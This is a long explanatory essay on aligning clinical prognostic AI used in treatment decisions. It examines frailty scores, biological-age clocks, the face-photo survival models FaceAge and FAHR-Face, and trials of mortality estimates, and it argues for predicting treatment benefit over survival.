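# Aligning clinical AI that helps decide who receives intensive treatment

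## How a survival estimate comes to decide treatment

A prognostic model estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death within six months, from a patient's current data, including age, diagnoses, blood results and sometimes a scan or photograph. Intensive care units have had such models for decades. The best known of them, APACHE, estimates a critically ill patient's risk of dying in hospital. It was already in its third version when Thibault (1997), in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients*, urged caution about using it to decide when to stop treating someone. Newer models use machine learning, and some report frailty or a "biological age" instead of a probability. Any of these models can change who receives intensive treatment, which is treatment with a high burden or cost, such as full-dose chemotherapy, major surgery, curative radiotherapy or life support.

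Developers build a prognostic model from the records of past patients, so they need an outcome that those records include. Thibault observed that death is the easiest outcome to model, but patients and families also want to know how well someone will live after leaving intensive care. Death then serves as a proxy outcome, a measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what its users care about.

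The records also reflect the treatment policy of their time, the rule or habit that determined which patients received a treatment. If a hospital rarely ventilated frail patients, a model trained on its records mostly estimates how frail patients fare without a ventilator. If clinicians then withhold ventilators because of the estimate, it can become a self-fulfilling prediction, which makes the predicted outcome more likely by changing treatment. A forecast of death also does not measure treatment benefit, which is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with the treatment and without it.

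### Measuring frailty

Frailty means reduced bodily reserve, which makes a person more likely to do badly after illness or treatment. Researchers measure it in two main ways. The review *Frailty in Geriatrics* dates both to 2001.

One way to measure frailty is by physical signs. *Frailty in older adults* (2001) followed 5,317 people aged 65 and over and counted someone as frail if they had at least three of five signs: unintended loss of 10 pounds in a year, exhaustion, weak grip, slow walking and low physical activity. People with one or two signs formed an intermediate group. About 7% of the sample was frail. Over the next three years, frail people had more falls, hospital stays and deaths, and the difference shrank but persisted after adjustment for their illnesses and social circumstances. Frailty overlapped with disability and chronic disease but was distinct from both.

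The other measure, the frailty index, is the proportion of listed health deficits that a person has. *A standard procedure for creating a frailty index* (Searle, Mitnitski and colleagues, 2008) explains how to build one. The investigator lists at least 30 to 40 deficits, which can be symptoms, diseases, disabilities or abnormal test results. A person with 10 deficits out of 40 has an index of 0.25. The deficits must become more common with age and must span several body systems. Grey hair does not qualify because it is not a health problem, and the long-sightedness of middle age does not qualify because nearly everyone has it by 55. The choice of deficits seems to matter surprisingly little. When Searle and colleagues recalculated their index many times with a random 80% of the items, the rate at which people accumulated deficits hardly changed.

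The Clinical Frailty Scale takes much less work. Its developers, at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia, meant it to summarize what an experienced clinician had already found when examining an older person. According to Dalhousie's *Clinical Frailty Scale* page, it had seven points in 2005 and gained two more in 2007, when the developers split the top grade, which had combined severe frailty with terminal illness. Rockwood and Theou (2020) describe the present levels roughly as follows.

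| Level | Name | Typical state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very fit | Vigorous activity every day |
| 2 | Fit | Regular activity, less often or less vigorous |
| 3 | Managing well | Symptoms mostly controlled and not limiting |
| 4 | Very mild frailty | Independent, but slowed by symptoms |
| 5 | Mild frailty | Needs help with tasks such as shopping or banking |
| 6 | Moderate frailty | Needs some help with bathing |
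| 7 | Severe frailty | Increasingly dependent for personal care |
| 8 | Very severe frailty | Takes to bed, often for weeks before death |
| 9 | Terminally ill | Dying, whatever the earlier level of function |

Except at level 9, the rater scores the person's condition before the present illness, since someone who was fit two weeks ago can look frail in an emergency department. Two raters may disagree, but Rockwood and Theou accept this as inherent in a scale that rests on judgement, and prefer it to trying to automate the scoring. They are firmer about age, because the scale has largely not been validated in younger people, and dependence after a spinal injury at 30 does not imply the same chance of survival as the same dependence at 85.

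### Biological age

Biological age is an estimate of how aged a body is, compared with the years since birth. The difference between the two is the age gap. Mitnitski, Graham and colleagues (2002), in *Frailty, fitness and late-life mortality in relation to chronological and biological age*, derived one directly from a count of 20 deficits in older Canadians. A person's biological age is the age at which the average person (in their sample, the average person without cognitive impairment) has the same share of deficits, *q*:

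biological age = 126.65 + 26.09 × ln(*q*)

Three deficits out of 20 correspond to an age of about 77. A 67-year-old with three deficits therefore has an age gap of plus ten years and counts as frail, while an 87-year-old with the same three has a gap of minus ten and counts as fit.

Most recent "clocks" are machine-learning models, and what they measure depends on what their developers trained them to predict. Cheema, Boztepe and colleagues (2026), in *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, sort them into generations. The earliest learned to predict chronological age from data such as chemical marks on DNA, as did many of the newer clocks that use heart tracings, retinal images or, in FaceAge's case, a photograph of the face. Their developers treat the prediction error as the age gap, which is a little awkward because a perfectly accurate clock of this kind would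 show no gap.

Second-generation clocks learn to predict illness or death instead. A current example is the clock that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TGAge*, built for residents of American assisted living facilities. It estimates each resident's risk of death within three years twice, once from age and sex alone and once with 24 routine measurements added, and takes the ratio *R* of the fuller estimate to the simpler one. Then:

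age gap = log₂(*R*) × (years of ageing over which the risk of death doubles)

If the risk of death doubled every eight years, a woman of 75 with twice the risk expected at her age would have a biological age of 83. That figure is her predicted risk of death expressed in years. A clinician who treats it as evidence separate from a mortality estimate counts the same evidence twice.

Cheema and colleagues report that the field has no agreed standard for judging whether a measure of biological age is adequate, and little evidence on how a high result should change a patient's care. A high result may reflect faster ageing or a disease the clinician already knows about.

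### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Suppose a model puts five patients' chances of dying within six months at 80%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The patients at 80% and 40% die and the other three live.

Ranking accuracy, usually written AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients die and three survive, there are six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Suppose the model orders five pairs correctly but gets one wrong, giving a 40% risk of death to the patient who died and 50% to the one who survived. Its AUC is then 5/6, or about 0.83.

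Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, so about 30% of patients given a 30% chance of an outcome should have it. The five predictions add up to 2.0 deaths and two patients died, so the model is right on average, though five patients are too few for any finer check. Halving every prediction would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but the model would then predict one death where two occurred. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its risks by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

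That line is a threshold, the score above or below which a treatment is offered, limited or refused. If a hospital refused an operation at a predicted risk of 50% or more, it would refuse two of the five patients, one of whom lived, using the original model, and none using the halved model. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold rests on medical grounds, because it expresses how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. For extensive ovarian surgery, a common threshold is a 10% chance of cancer, which means accepting nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, a disagreement that even a high AUC cannot settle.

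The tools clinicians use to estimate survival often rank patients only moderately well. In the original study of the Clinical Frailty Scale, *A global clinical measure of fitness and frailty in elderly people* (2005), the AUC was 0.77 for death within 18 months and 0.70 for death within 70 months. *Validation of the Clinical Frailty Scale for predicting 90-day mortality* found an AUC of only 0.62 among 4,639 Australian inpatients aged 75 and over. These patients had all screened as at risk of nearing the end of life, and ranking is harder when everyone is ill, but clinicians are most likely to want a forecast for patients like these.

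### Right about the group, wrong about the patient

In an extreme example from Thibault, a model predicts 50% mortality for 100 intensive care patients, and 50 die. The prediction is exactly right for the group, but anyone who used it to pick out the 50 who would die could misclassify all 100.

Part of this is chance, which no model can remove. The rest comes from the model itself, and Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the sample, statistical method, measurement definitions and source hospital. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients. The average AUC was above 0.9. Even with 10,000 synthetic patients in each training set, the range containing 95% of the estimates for a single patient averaged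 39 percentage points, and for one patient it was 99. For a typical patient, 11% of the models gave an estimate on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority, and larger samples barely reduced that figure. These models were diagnostic and ranked patients unusually well, and forecasts of death may well be less stable.

Survival estimates face what statisticians call the reference class problem. A 78-year-old former smoker with heart failure belongs to the group of 78-year-olds, the group of former smokers and any number of narrower groups, each with its own death rate, and nothing in the data makes one of these rates *the* patient's risk. Barreñada and colleagues still think it reasonable to use a model that improves decisions across a population, provided that it informs care and does not dictate it. Thibault noted that errors about individuals may matter less to society if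 the predictions are sound overall, but that they matter more than anything else to a family deciding about one patient.

### Four routes from score to treatment

In the simplest arrangement, a clinician weighs the score with everything else. Geriatricians ordinarily use the Clinical Frailty Scale this way, to judge prognosis and to set goals such as climbing the stairs at home. The clinician can discount a score that clearly doesn't fit the patient.

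A guideline can instead set a cut-off. Rockwood and Theou noted that during the COVID-19 pandemic, international practice seemed to settle on excluding people from intensive care if their frailty level was at or above a threshold of 5 or 6. With a cut-off, whoever writes the guideline makes the value judgement, and a small scoring error matters a great deal for patients near the cut-off but hardly at all for others.

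An allocation system ranks patients against each other, so a patient's own score no longer determines the result alone. The same person could get a bed on Monday but not on Friday because fitter patients had arrived in between. The triage scheme in *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources during COVID-19 pandemic* works this way, with the frailty score setting the degree of priority.

Finally, a private insurer or public health service could make coverage depend on the score, for example by funding a drug only for patients whose predicted survival exceeds a set number of months. People could apply such a rule without ever meeting the patient, and the clinician may learn of it only when a claim is rejected.

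### Three reasons for withholding treatment

Doctors may decide against intensive care for an 84-year-old woman with severe pneumonia and a frailty level of 7 for several reasons. They may believe that weeks on a ventilator would leave her worse off than gentler care would, that the treatment would not work, or that it could help her but someone else needs the bed more.

To judge a treatment futile is to believe that it cannot achieve its purpose for this patient. *Ethical failings of CPSO policy and the health care consent act* takes a strict definition from the American Thoracic Society, under which a treatment is futile only if it cannot produce its intended physiological effect. Looser definitions also include treatments that offer a very low chance of benefit or would leave the patient with a very poor quality of life. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* objects that any numerical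 cut-off, whether 1% or 0.01%, is arbitrary, and that a patient who would otherwise certainly die may reasonably want a very small chance of survival.

Only the decision to keep the bed for someone else is rationing, which means withholding a potentially beneficial treatment because of scarcity or cost. *Medical futility and its challenges* distinguishes rationing from futility, in which the treatment would not help the patient even if it were free and nobody else wanted it.

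A frailty score of 7 fits all three explanations. *Frailty Triage* points out that frailty affects the chance of survival, and the length and quality of life afterwards, so a note reading "too frail for intensive care" could mean any of the three or a mixture. A claim of harm requires evidence about what the treatment does to people like her, and her own view of the burden. A claim of futility requires evidence that the treatment fails. Rationing requires comparing her with other patients under a defensible rule, and she is entitled to know that her care was rationed.

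### What alignment means for these models

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what people want. Patients, clinicians, hospitals and insurers want different things from a survival estimate, so judging whether these models are aligned requires examining what the developers trained the model to predict, how the decision rule uses the prediction, and whose interests the result serves. Even a well-calibrated forecast of death can do harm if the decision rule denies surgery to the people who would benefit most from it.

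There are four main views on how a survival estimate should affect treatment. Advocates of accurate prognosis hold that clinicians already act on their own guesses about survival, so a better estimate will lead to better decisions. Advocates of predicting treatment benefit reply that a patient with a poor outlook may still gain a great deal from treatment, and that the model should estimate that gain. Those who put the patient's goals first argue that no estimate can decide treatment until the patient has explained how much a longer life would matter to them and what they would give up or endure for it. Those who focus on shared resources argue that when beds, organs or money run short, treatment should go where it is likely to do the most good, even though some patients who could have benefited will go without.

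## The case for more accurate prognosis

Advocates of more accurate prognosis point out that doctors already notice how old and how strong a patient looks, and that this impression affects how much treatment they offer. Mass General Brigham's *FaceAge and the Next Frontier of Patient Care* calls this an "eyeball test" and gives the example of two 65-year-olds with the same diagnosis, one vigorous and one frail, who may get different treatment plans because of it. Doctors also rely on chronological age. Raymond Mak, a radiation oncologist at the same Boston hospital network, points out in Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) that age is among the first numbers a doctor enters into a risk calculator, and asks, "Why not use something that might be more precise for an individual?"

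On this view, a hospital that refuses to use a prognostic model still relies on its doctors' private predictions, which vary from doctor to doctor and which hardly anyone checks afterwards. The model's estimates could at least be checked, and they could help patients who would otherwise get too much treatment or too little. Someone who cannot withstand full-dose chemotherapy might avoid weeks of sickness that would not extend their life. A fit 80-year-old might get an operation that a surgeon would otherwise refuse because of age.

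Palliative care researchers, who study the care of people with serious illness, add that accurate prognosis helps doctors discuss patients' wishes in time. A doctor who thinks a patient has a year left sees no hurry to discuss how the patient wants to spend it. If the patient has only two months, the discussion may come too late or never happen, and treatment continues by default.

### How well doctors predict survival

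The best-known evidence comes from *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000). Christakis and Lamont asked 343 doctors who were referring 468 patients to hospice care how long each patient would live. Half the patients died within 24 days. Only 20% of the estimates were within 33% of the actual survival time, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, the doctors overestimated survival about fivefold. Doctors who had known a patient for longer made larger errors.

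Later reviews give a slightly better picture of doctors' accuracy. *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare et al., 2003) combined 1,563 predictions from eight studies. The median prediction was 42 days and the median survival was 29, so doctors were again too optimistic, but by much less than a factor of five. Patients whom doctors expected to live longer generally did. *A systematic review of predictions of survival in palliative care* (White et al., 2016) covered 42 studies and found that when clinicians chose among categories such as days, weeks or months, the share of correct answers ranged from 23% to 78%. No profession was clearly more accurate than the others.

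Statistical models do not always predict survival better than clinicians. *The SUPPORT prognostic model* (Knaus et al., 1995) compared a model with the doctors of seriously ill patients in five American teaching hospitals. The model and the doctors were about equally good at ranking patients by their chance of surviving six months, with an AUC of roughly 0.78 each, and combining their predictions raised the AUC to 0.82. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II* (Stone et al., 2021) tested a British prognostic tool on more than 1,800 people with incurable cancer. The version that used blood tests was about as accurate as a joint estimate by a doctor and a nurse.

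Doctors, then, seem to rank patients tolerably well but to be too hopeful about all of them, so their calibration is worse than their ranking. A model could correct this fault. But the studies of hospice and palliative patients can support only half of the advocates' case. They followed people who were already close to death, and mostly found that doctors were too optimistic. They cannot show how often doctors expect a poor outcome for an older person who would have done well, because such a person would seldom have been in the sample.

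### Reading age from a photograph

FaceAge is the most prominent attempt to replace the eyeball test with a measurement. *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks, one that finds the face in a photograph and another that turns the face into a list of numbers and estimates an age from them.

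The developers used photographs of 58,851 people they presumed to be healthy. They trained the model on 56,304 of these, from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and kept the remaining 2,547, from another public collection, for a first check. They excluded patients from training so that they could treat a patient's age gap as a sign of poor health.

Bontempi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the people in the public photographs were of average health for their age. They could not confirm this because the photographs came without health records. Many of the people were actors and politicians, some of whom may have had cosmetic surgery or retouched pictures. Among people aged 60 and over, the estimates missed the true age by 4.1 years on average.

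The team then applied FaceAge to 6,196 cancer patients in the Netherlands and the United States, using the photographs that radiotherapy clinics routinely take before treatment. On average the patients looked 4.8 years older than they were, while the presumed-healthy people in the checking set looked about four months older. Most news reports gave the patients' gap as five years. But most of that gap also appeared in 535 patients without invasive cancer, whom the clinics had treated for benign tumours or for an early breast condition that had not spread. Their median gap was 3.4 years, against 4.6 for the cancer patients. Some of the gap may come from clinic lighting or from the celebrities in the training set.

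The evidence linking apparent age to survival is stronger. Bontempi and colleagues found that among 4,906 patients in Maastricht, each extra decade of apparent age went with a 15% higher rate of death at any given time (a hazard ratio of 1.15), after adjusting for true age, sex and type of cancer. The hazard ratio was also 1.15 among 573 Boston patients with cancers of the chest, and 1.12 among 717 with metastatic disease. In both Boston groups, apparent age significantly predicted survival but true age did not. This is probably the developers' best result, because it suggests that a face gives information that a date of birth does not. Among the Maastricht patients with lung cancer, however, the association between apparent age and survival was no longer significant once the team had adjusted for age and sex.

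Oncologists already use performance status, a short scale of how well a patient manages everyday activity, to judge who can take strong treatment. The age gap did not differ significantly between the levels of that scale. Bontempi and colleagues take this to mean that FaceAge captures something new about the patient. It could equally mean that an old-looking face is a poor guide to physical reserve, which is what a doctor most wants to know before prescribing intensive treatment.

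### What the doctors' survey compared

The most quoted result about FaceAge is that it raised doctors' accuracy from an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80. This result comes from a survey in which ten people judged whether each of 100 patients would be alive in six months. The team drew the patients at random from the Boston group with metastatic cancer, who had seen doctors about palliative treatment. Five of the judges were senior oncologists or palliative care physicians, three were oncology trainees and two were researchers with no clinical training. The clinicians made their predictions in rounds, with more information in each.

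| Basis of the prediction | AUC for six-month survival |
|---|---|
| Doctor with the photograph | 0.61 |
| Doctor with the photograph and clinical chart | 0.74 |
| Doctor with the photograph, chart and risk model | 0.80 |
| Risk model without a doctor | 0.81 |

The risk model in the last two rows combined FaceAge with ten facts from the patient's chart, including the type of cancer, performance status, sites of metastasis, recent hospital admissions and earlier courses of chemotherapy. The step from 0.74 to 0.80 therefore compares doctors who read only the chart with doctors who also saw the model's output. The survey had no round with a model built from the chart alone, so the team could not isolate what the face contributed. Some or most of the gain may have come from weighing ordinary clinical facts consistently.

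A separate test in the same paper comes closer to isolating what the face contributes. TEACHH, an established score for patients who receive palliative radiotherapy, uses age as one of its inputs. When Bontempi and colleagues replaced true age with FaceAge, the score separated patients slightly better. Median survival was 0.21 years instead of 0.24 in the highest-risk group, a difference of about 11 days, and 2.2 years instead of 1.9 in the lowest-risk group.

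Clinicians in the study scored 0.61 with photographs alone and 0.74 with the chart. The higher score is respectable for this kind of forecast and close to what the doctors in Knaus's study managed. Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age*, the press release for the study, said that clinicians did only slightly better than a coin flip even with clinical context, but that description fits the score they reached with photographs alone.

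The survey supports the advocates on consistency. The best senior physician sorted patients into two groups with median survivals of 4.8 and 13.2 months, while the worst produced groups whose survival did not differ significantly. The risk model helped the weakest forecasters most, so a patient's forecast would depend less on which doctor was on duty. However, the final row of the table shows that doctors who saw the model's estimate did no better than the model alone, which gives little support to the expectation that doctors will correct its errors.

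### Larger samples and newer models

*FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification* (Lee, Haugg and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 24,556 patients aged 60 and over who had radiotherapy for 28 types of cancer between 2008 and 2023. About 65% looked older than they were. Patients who looked at least ten years older had a hazard ratio for death of 1.26 after adjustment, and their odds of dying within 30 days were 38% higher. Those who looked at least five years younger had a hazard ratio of 0.90.

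A hazard ratio of 1.26 is easier to judge as a survival rate. Suppose 50 in 100 patients would be alive after a year. If the ratio stayed constant over that year, about 42 in 100 otherwise similar patients who looked ten years older than they were would be alive. A difference of eight in 100 would interest an insurer or someone planning a trial, but it seems unlikely to settle whether one patient should have chemotherapy. Hugo Aerts, who leads the research with Mak, told the Harvard Gazette that the original model gave a clear signal only for people who looked much older or younger than their age, and a noisier one for everybody else.

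The group has also measured how fast patients' faces age between two courses of radiotherapy. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos*, patients' faces aged about 40% faster than their chronological age. Among patients who needed a second course within a year, those whose faces aged fastest lived a median of 4.1 months, against 6.5 months for those whose facial ageing slowed. When the courses were two to four years apart, the medians were 15.2 and 36.5 months. These differences are large, but rapid facial ageing during cancer treatment may reflect an advancing cancer that the oncologist can already see on a scan.

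In October 2026 the same group published two further models in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Haugg, Lee and colleagues had described how they made them in an earlier manuscript, *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (2025). They took more than 40 million unlabelled photographs of faces, hid patches of each one and trained a network to fill in the missing parts, which taught it a good deal about how faces vary. They then adapted the network to estimate age and survival. They trained FAHR-FaceAge on about 750,000 photographs of people whose age was known, and FAHR-FaceSurvival on photographs of 34,389 cancer patients who had received radiotherapy, with a record of whether and when each had died.

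FAHR-FaceSurvival therefore predicts death directly, without first estimating apparent age, and it ranks patients by risk much more accurately. Haugg and colleagues measured ranking with the C-index, the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner. The age gap from FAHR-FaceAge had a C-index of 0.57, up from 0.52 for the original FaceAge but still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. FAHR-FaceSurvival reached 0.72. A similar network trained only on the cancer patients' photographs, without the 40 million other faces, reached 0.66.

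FAHR-FaceSurvival gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers tested it on 3,820 patients whose photographs they had held back from training. Rice (2026) reports in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death* that 64 of the 122 patients with scores of 0.9 or more (52.5%) died within 90 days, compared with 20 of the 975 patients with scores of 0.1 or less (about 2%).

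A doctor would take that contrast seriously, but three features of the data limit what it shows. First, it compares only the two ends of the scale, and the other 2,723 patients (71%) had scores in between. Second, the death counts are not adjusted for what the oncologist already knows. Haugg and colleagues found a median score of 0.24 for cancers that had not spread and 0.43 for those that had, so the score partly reflects advanced disease. When they adjusted for age, cancer site, the aim of treatment and a few other factors, the hazard ratio for each extra 0.1 of score fell from 1.32 to 1.17. That adjustment did not include performance status, so they have not shown how much the photograph adds to an ordinary examination. Third, the association was weaker in Maastricht than in Boston, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.09 for the same step among 4,892 patients.

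The scores also differed by sex, with a median of 0.36 for women and 0.21 for men. A clinic that used one threshold for everyone would flag more women, which would be right only if the women were at greater risk. About 88% of the test patients were White, and the association with survival was not statistically significant among the few Hispanic patients.

### What the developers propose and have not yet tested

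Bontempi and colleagues give the example of a fit 75-year-old with a biological age of 65, who might tolerate treatment better, respond better and live longer than a 60-year-old with a biological age of 70. According to the Harvard Gazette, a physician might suggest more aggressive treatment for the biologically younger of two people born in the same year, and a gentler course for the biologically older, frailer one. Haugg and colleagues go further, writing that a single photograph could flag patients "unlikely to tolerate aggressive therapy" where a formal frailty assessment is impractical, and that this would improve quality of life and the allocation of resources.

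In Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026), Mak says that doctors need better ways to estimate reserve and frailty before they recommend radiation, surgery or drugs, and that the score is meant to support personal treatment decisions without replacing a physician's judgement. Bontempi and colleagues list insurers' use of face-based survival estimates among the possible misuses and call for strong regulation.

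The published studies of FaceAge and its successors measured survival, so they do not show whether a photograph can identify people who cannot tolerate aggressive therapy. Showing that would require recording who suffered severe side effects, who abandoned treatment early and who lost their independence, then comparing those records with the scores. Survival does not establish tolerance, because a patient may tolerate treatment well and still die within 90 days of an untreatable cancer, while another may live for years after a severe reaction. The training labels also did not record how each patient would have fared with a different treatment.

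No published trial has compared outcomes for patients whose doctors received a face-based score with outcomes for patients whose doctors did not. Haugg and colleagues name prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the time of the prediction, as a next step. Mass General Brigham says it is launching clinical trials to evaluate how well the measures predict outcomes, which is a different question from whether using them helps patients.

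Work in other settings has similar gaps. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* applied face age to early-stage lung cancer. Its patients were mostly White and came from the clinics of one cancer centre in one American state, and it did not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures. The paper calls for larger and more diverse studies before wider clinical use. Mass General Brigham has applied for patents on the newer models and already lets members of the public upload a photograph and receive a FaceAge as part of a research study.

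### Whether a forecast changes care

Even a perfect forecast doesn't help if the doctor who receives it does nothing differently. A very large American trial found in 1995 that doctors who were given forecasts did not change their practice.

The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT) enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five teaching hospitals. About half died within six months. For the first two years, the investigators only observed care. They found that fewer than half of the physicians knew when their patients did not want resuscitation, and that nearly half of do-not-resuscitate orders were written within two days of death.

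The investigators then ran a controlled trial with 4,804 further patients. Doctors in the intervention group received printed estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, the likely result of resuscitation and the risk of severe disability. A trained nurse talked repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff about the forecast, pain and the patient's wishes. This was a strong version of what advocates of accurate prognosis recommend, because the model was well tested and the nurse's job was to make sure the information got across.

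The intervention changed none of the five outcomes the investigators had targeted. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders earlier or more often, and their knowledge of patients' wishes about resuscitation did not improve significantly. Patients who died still spent as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma. Patients reported no less pain, and hospitals used no fewer resources. About 40% of patients in the intervention group had discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group.

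The result counts against the view that doctors overtreat because they lack a good estimate of prognosis. Knaus and colleagues had shown that the doctors in SUPPORT could already rank their patients by chance of survival about as well as the model could, so its estimates may have added little to what they knew. The trial may also have left too much to the doctors. An estimate in the notes did not require them to take any particular action on a particular day, and treatment in hospital tends to continue unless someone decides to stop it.

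A quarter of a century later, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried a narrower approach, described in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020). Their machine-learning model used patients' electronic records to estimate their risk of dying within six months. The researchers wanted oncologists to hold more "serious illness conversations", in which a clinician asks patients what they understand about their illness and what they hope for and fear. One of the researchers told The ASCO Post, in *Reminders Based on Machine Learning Algorithms May Improve End of Life Care*, that clinicians do not have these conversations often enough and that it is hard to know when to have them.

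Each week, the clinicians received an email comparing their record of such conversations with their colleagues', and a list of their high-risk patients due in the coming week. They also got a text reminder on the day of the appointment, unless they had opted out for that patient. Clinics started at different times in a random order (a stepped-wedge design), so those still waiting could serve as controls for those that had begun.

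Over the first 16 weeks, with nearly 15,000 patients, the share of visits with a recorded conversation rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. The ASCO Post's *Behavioral Nudges Combined With Machine Learning Mortality Estimates* reported this as a tripling. At visits by high-risk patients, the share rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. Both increases were large in relative terms but started from a very low base, and most visits by high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation.

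The longer 2023 analysis covered 20,506 patients and 41,021 visits. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the prompts increased conversations for all patients and reduced the use of systemic therapy (chemotherapy and other drugs that act throughout the body) close to death. Among patients who died, 7.5% received such drugs shortly before death, compared with 10.4% in the control period. The trial found no effect on hospice admission, time in hospice, death in hospital, or the use of intensive care near the end of life.

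This trial is better evidence than anything yet available for FaceAge, because it measured what clinicians did. It is less clear that the forecasts changed their behaviour. The control clinics had neither the model nor the emails and texts, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the reminders. Conversations also increased with patients who were not at high risk, which suggests that comparison with colleagues had its own effect. The drop in late chemotherapy was one favourable result among several secondary outcomes. Every clinic was using the prompts for the last 24 of the trial's 40 weeks, so there were no control clinics during that period, and the final weeks overlapped with the first wave of COVID-19.

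A further weakness of counting treatment only among those who died is that it cannot show whether some patients who stopped chemotherapy would have lived longer with it, even when it shows that fewer dying patients had chemotherapy in their last weeks.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh et al., 2025) tested a default referral, rather than a reminder to the doctor, in a network of community cancer clinics in Tennessee. Software identified patients with advanced cancer who met criteria for palliative care and arranged a referral unless the oncologist cancelled it. About 44% of these patients saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% in clinics that continued as usual. As in the earlier reminder trial, fewer of those who died had received cancer drugs close to death. Together with SUPPORT, the two later trials suggest that the wording and timing of the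 request matter at least as much as the accuracy of the forecast.

### A prompt to talk and a rule that withholds

The Pennsylvania model and a rule for refusing treatment could use the same score, but a wrong score would have different consequences in each case. The Pennsylvania team counted patients as high-risk if their predicted chance of dying within six months was 10% or more. If the model is well calibrated, nine in ten patients right at that threshold will still be alive in six months. The threshold would be indefensible for refusing chemotherapy, but it is sensible for starting a conversation about patients' wishes. The nine who survive lose little by having that conversation early, although some will find it upsetting.

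In the FAHR-FaceSurvival results, 58 of the 122 patients with the highest scores were still alive after 90 days. If a high score had prompted a conversation about dying, those 58 would have had it somewhat sooner than they needed it. If treatment had been withheld from everyone with a score of 0.9 or more, all 58 would have lost the treatment they received, and some might have died as a result.

A conversation can also bring in facts that were not in the model's input. The patient may mention a daughter's wedding in the spring, say that the last course of chemotherapy was unbearable, or turn out to be far stronger than they look in the photograph. The doctor can then treat more, treat less or change nothing. A rule determines the treatment before any of this comes up, and it applies equally to patients whose prognosis is wrong.

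The distinction between the two can be hard to maintain in a busy clinic. A doctor who reads that a patient is unlikely to tolerate aggressive therapy may order a proper frailty assessment, or may never mention the stronger treatment. In the second case, the flag has worked as a rule, though nobody wrote one, and the patient has no explicit refusal to question. The figures showing a fall in late chemotherapy in Pennsylvania do not distinguish patients who decided against another course from patients whose doctors stopped offering one.

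## The case for predicting what treatment adds

Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if people acted differently, object to basing treatment decisions on survival forecasts, even accurate ones. A doctor considering chemotherapy needs to know how much better the patient would do with it than without it.

The objection dates back to at least 1987, when a paper stated that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) quotes this with approval. If a doctor uses a forecast to change a patient's treatment, the forecast no longer applies to that patient.

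For a patient with features *x*, such as age, frailty and stage of cancer, the treatment benefit is:

benefit(*x*) = P(survive if treated | *x*) − P(survive if untreated | *x*)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". A benefit of 0.20, or 20 percentage points, means that treating 100 such patients would result in 20 more survivors. A negative benefit means that fewer patients would survive with the treatment than without it. The formula also works for other outcomes, such as living at home a year later.

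An ordinary prognostic model estimates neither a patient's chance of survival with treatment nor the chance without it. Suppose doctors treated half of a group of similar patients, chosen at random, and 40% of the whole group survived. Survival could have been 50% with treatment and 30% without it, 40% either way, or 30% with treatment and 50% without. The treatment raises survival in the first case, doesn't change it in the second and lowers it in the third, but a perfectly calibrated model would predict 40% in all three.

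### Two groups and 100 courses of treatment

Imagine a hospital with 100 robust patients, 100 frail patients and enough of a drug to treat 100 people.

| One-year survival | Robust | Frail |
|---|---|---|
| With treatment | 75% | 50% |
| Without treatment | 70% | 30% |
| Treatment benefit | 5 points | 20 points |

If the hospital chooses the patients with the best predicted survival, it treats the robust group. After a year, 75 robust and 30 frail patients are alive, 105 in all. If it chooses the patients with the greatest benefit, it treats the frail group, and 70 robust and 50 frail patients survive, 120 in all. Treating nobody would leave 100 survivors, so the 100 courses save five lives under the first rule and 20 under the second. Choosing patients at random would save 12 or 13 on average, so a hospital that chose by predicted survival would do worse than chance even if its survival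 model were perfect.

The loss does not depend on scarcity. If the hospital had enough of the drug for everyone but refused it to anyone whose predicted survival was below 60%, 20 frail patients who could have lived would die.

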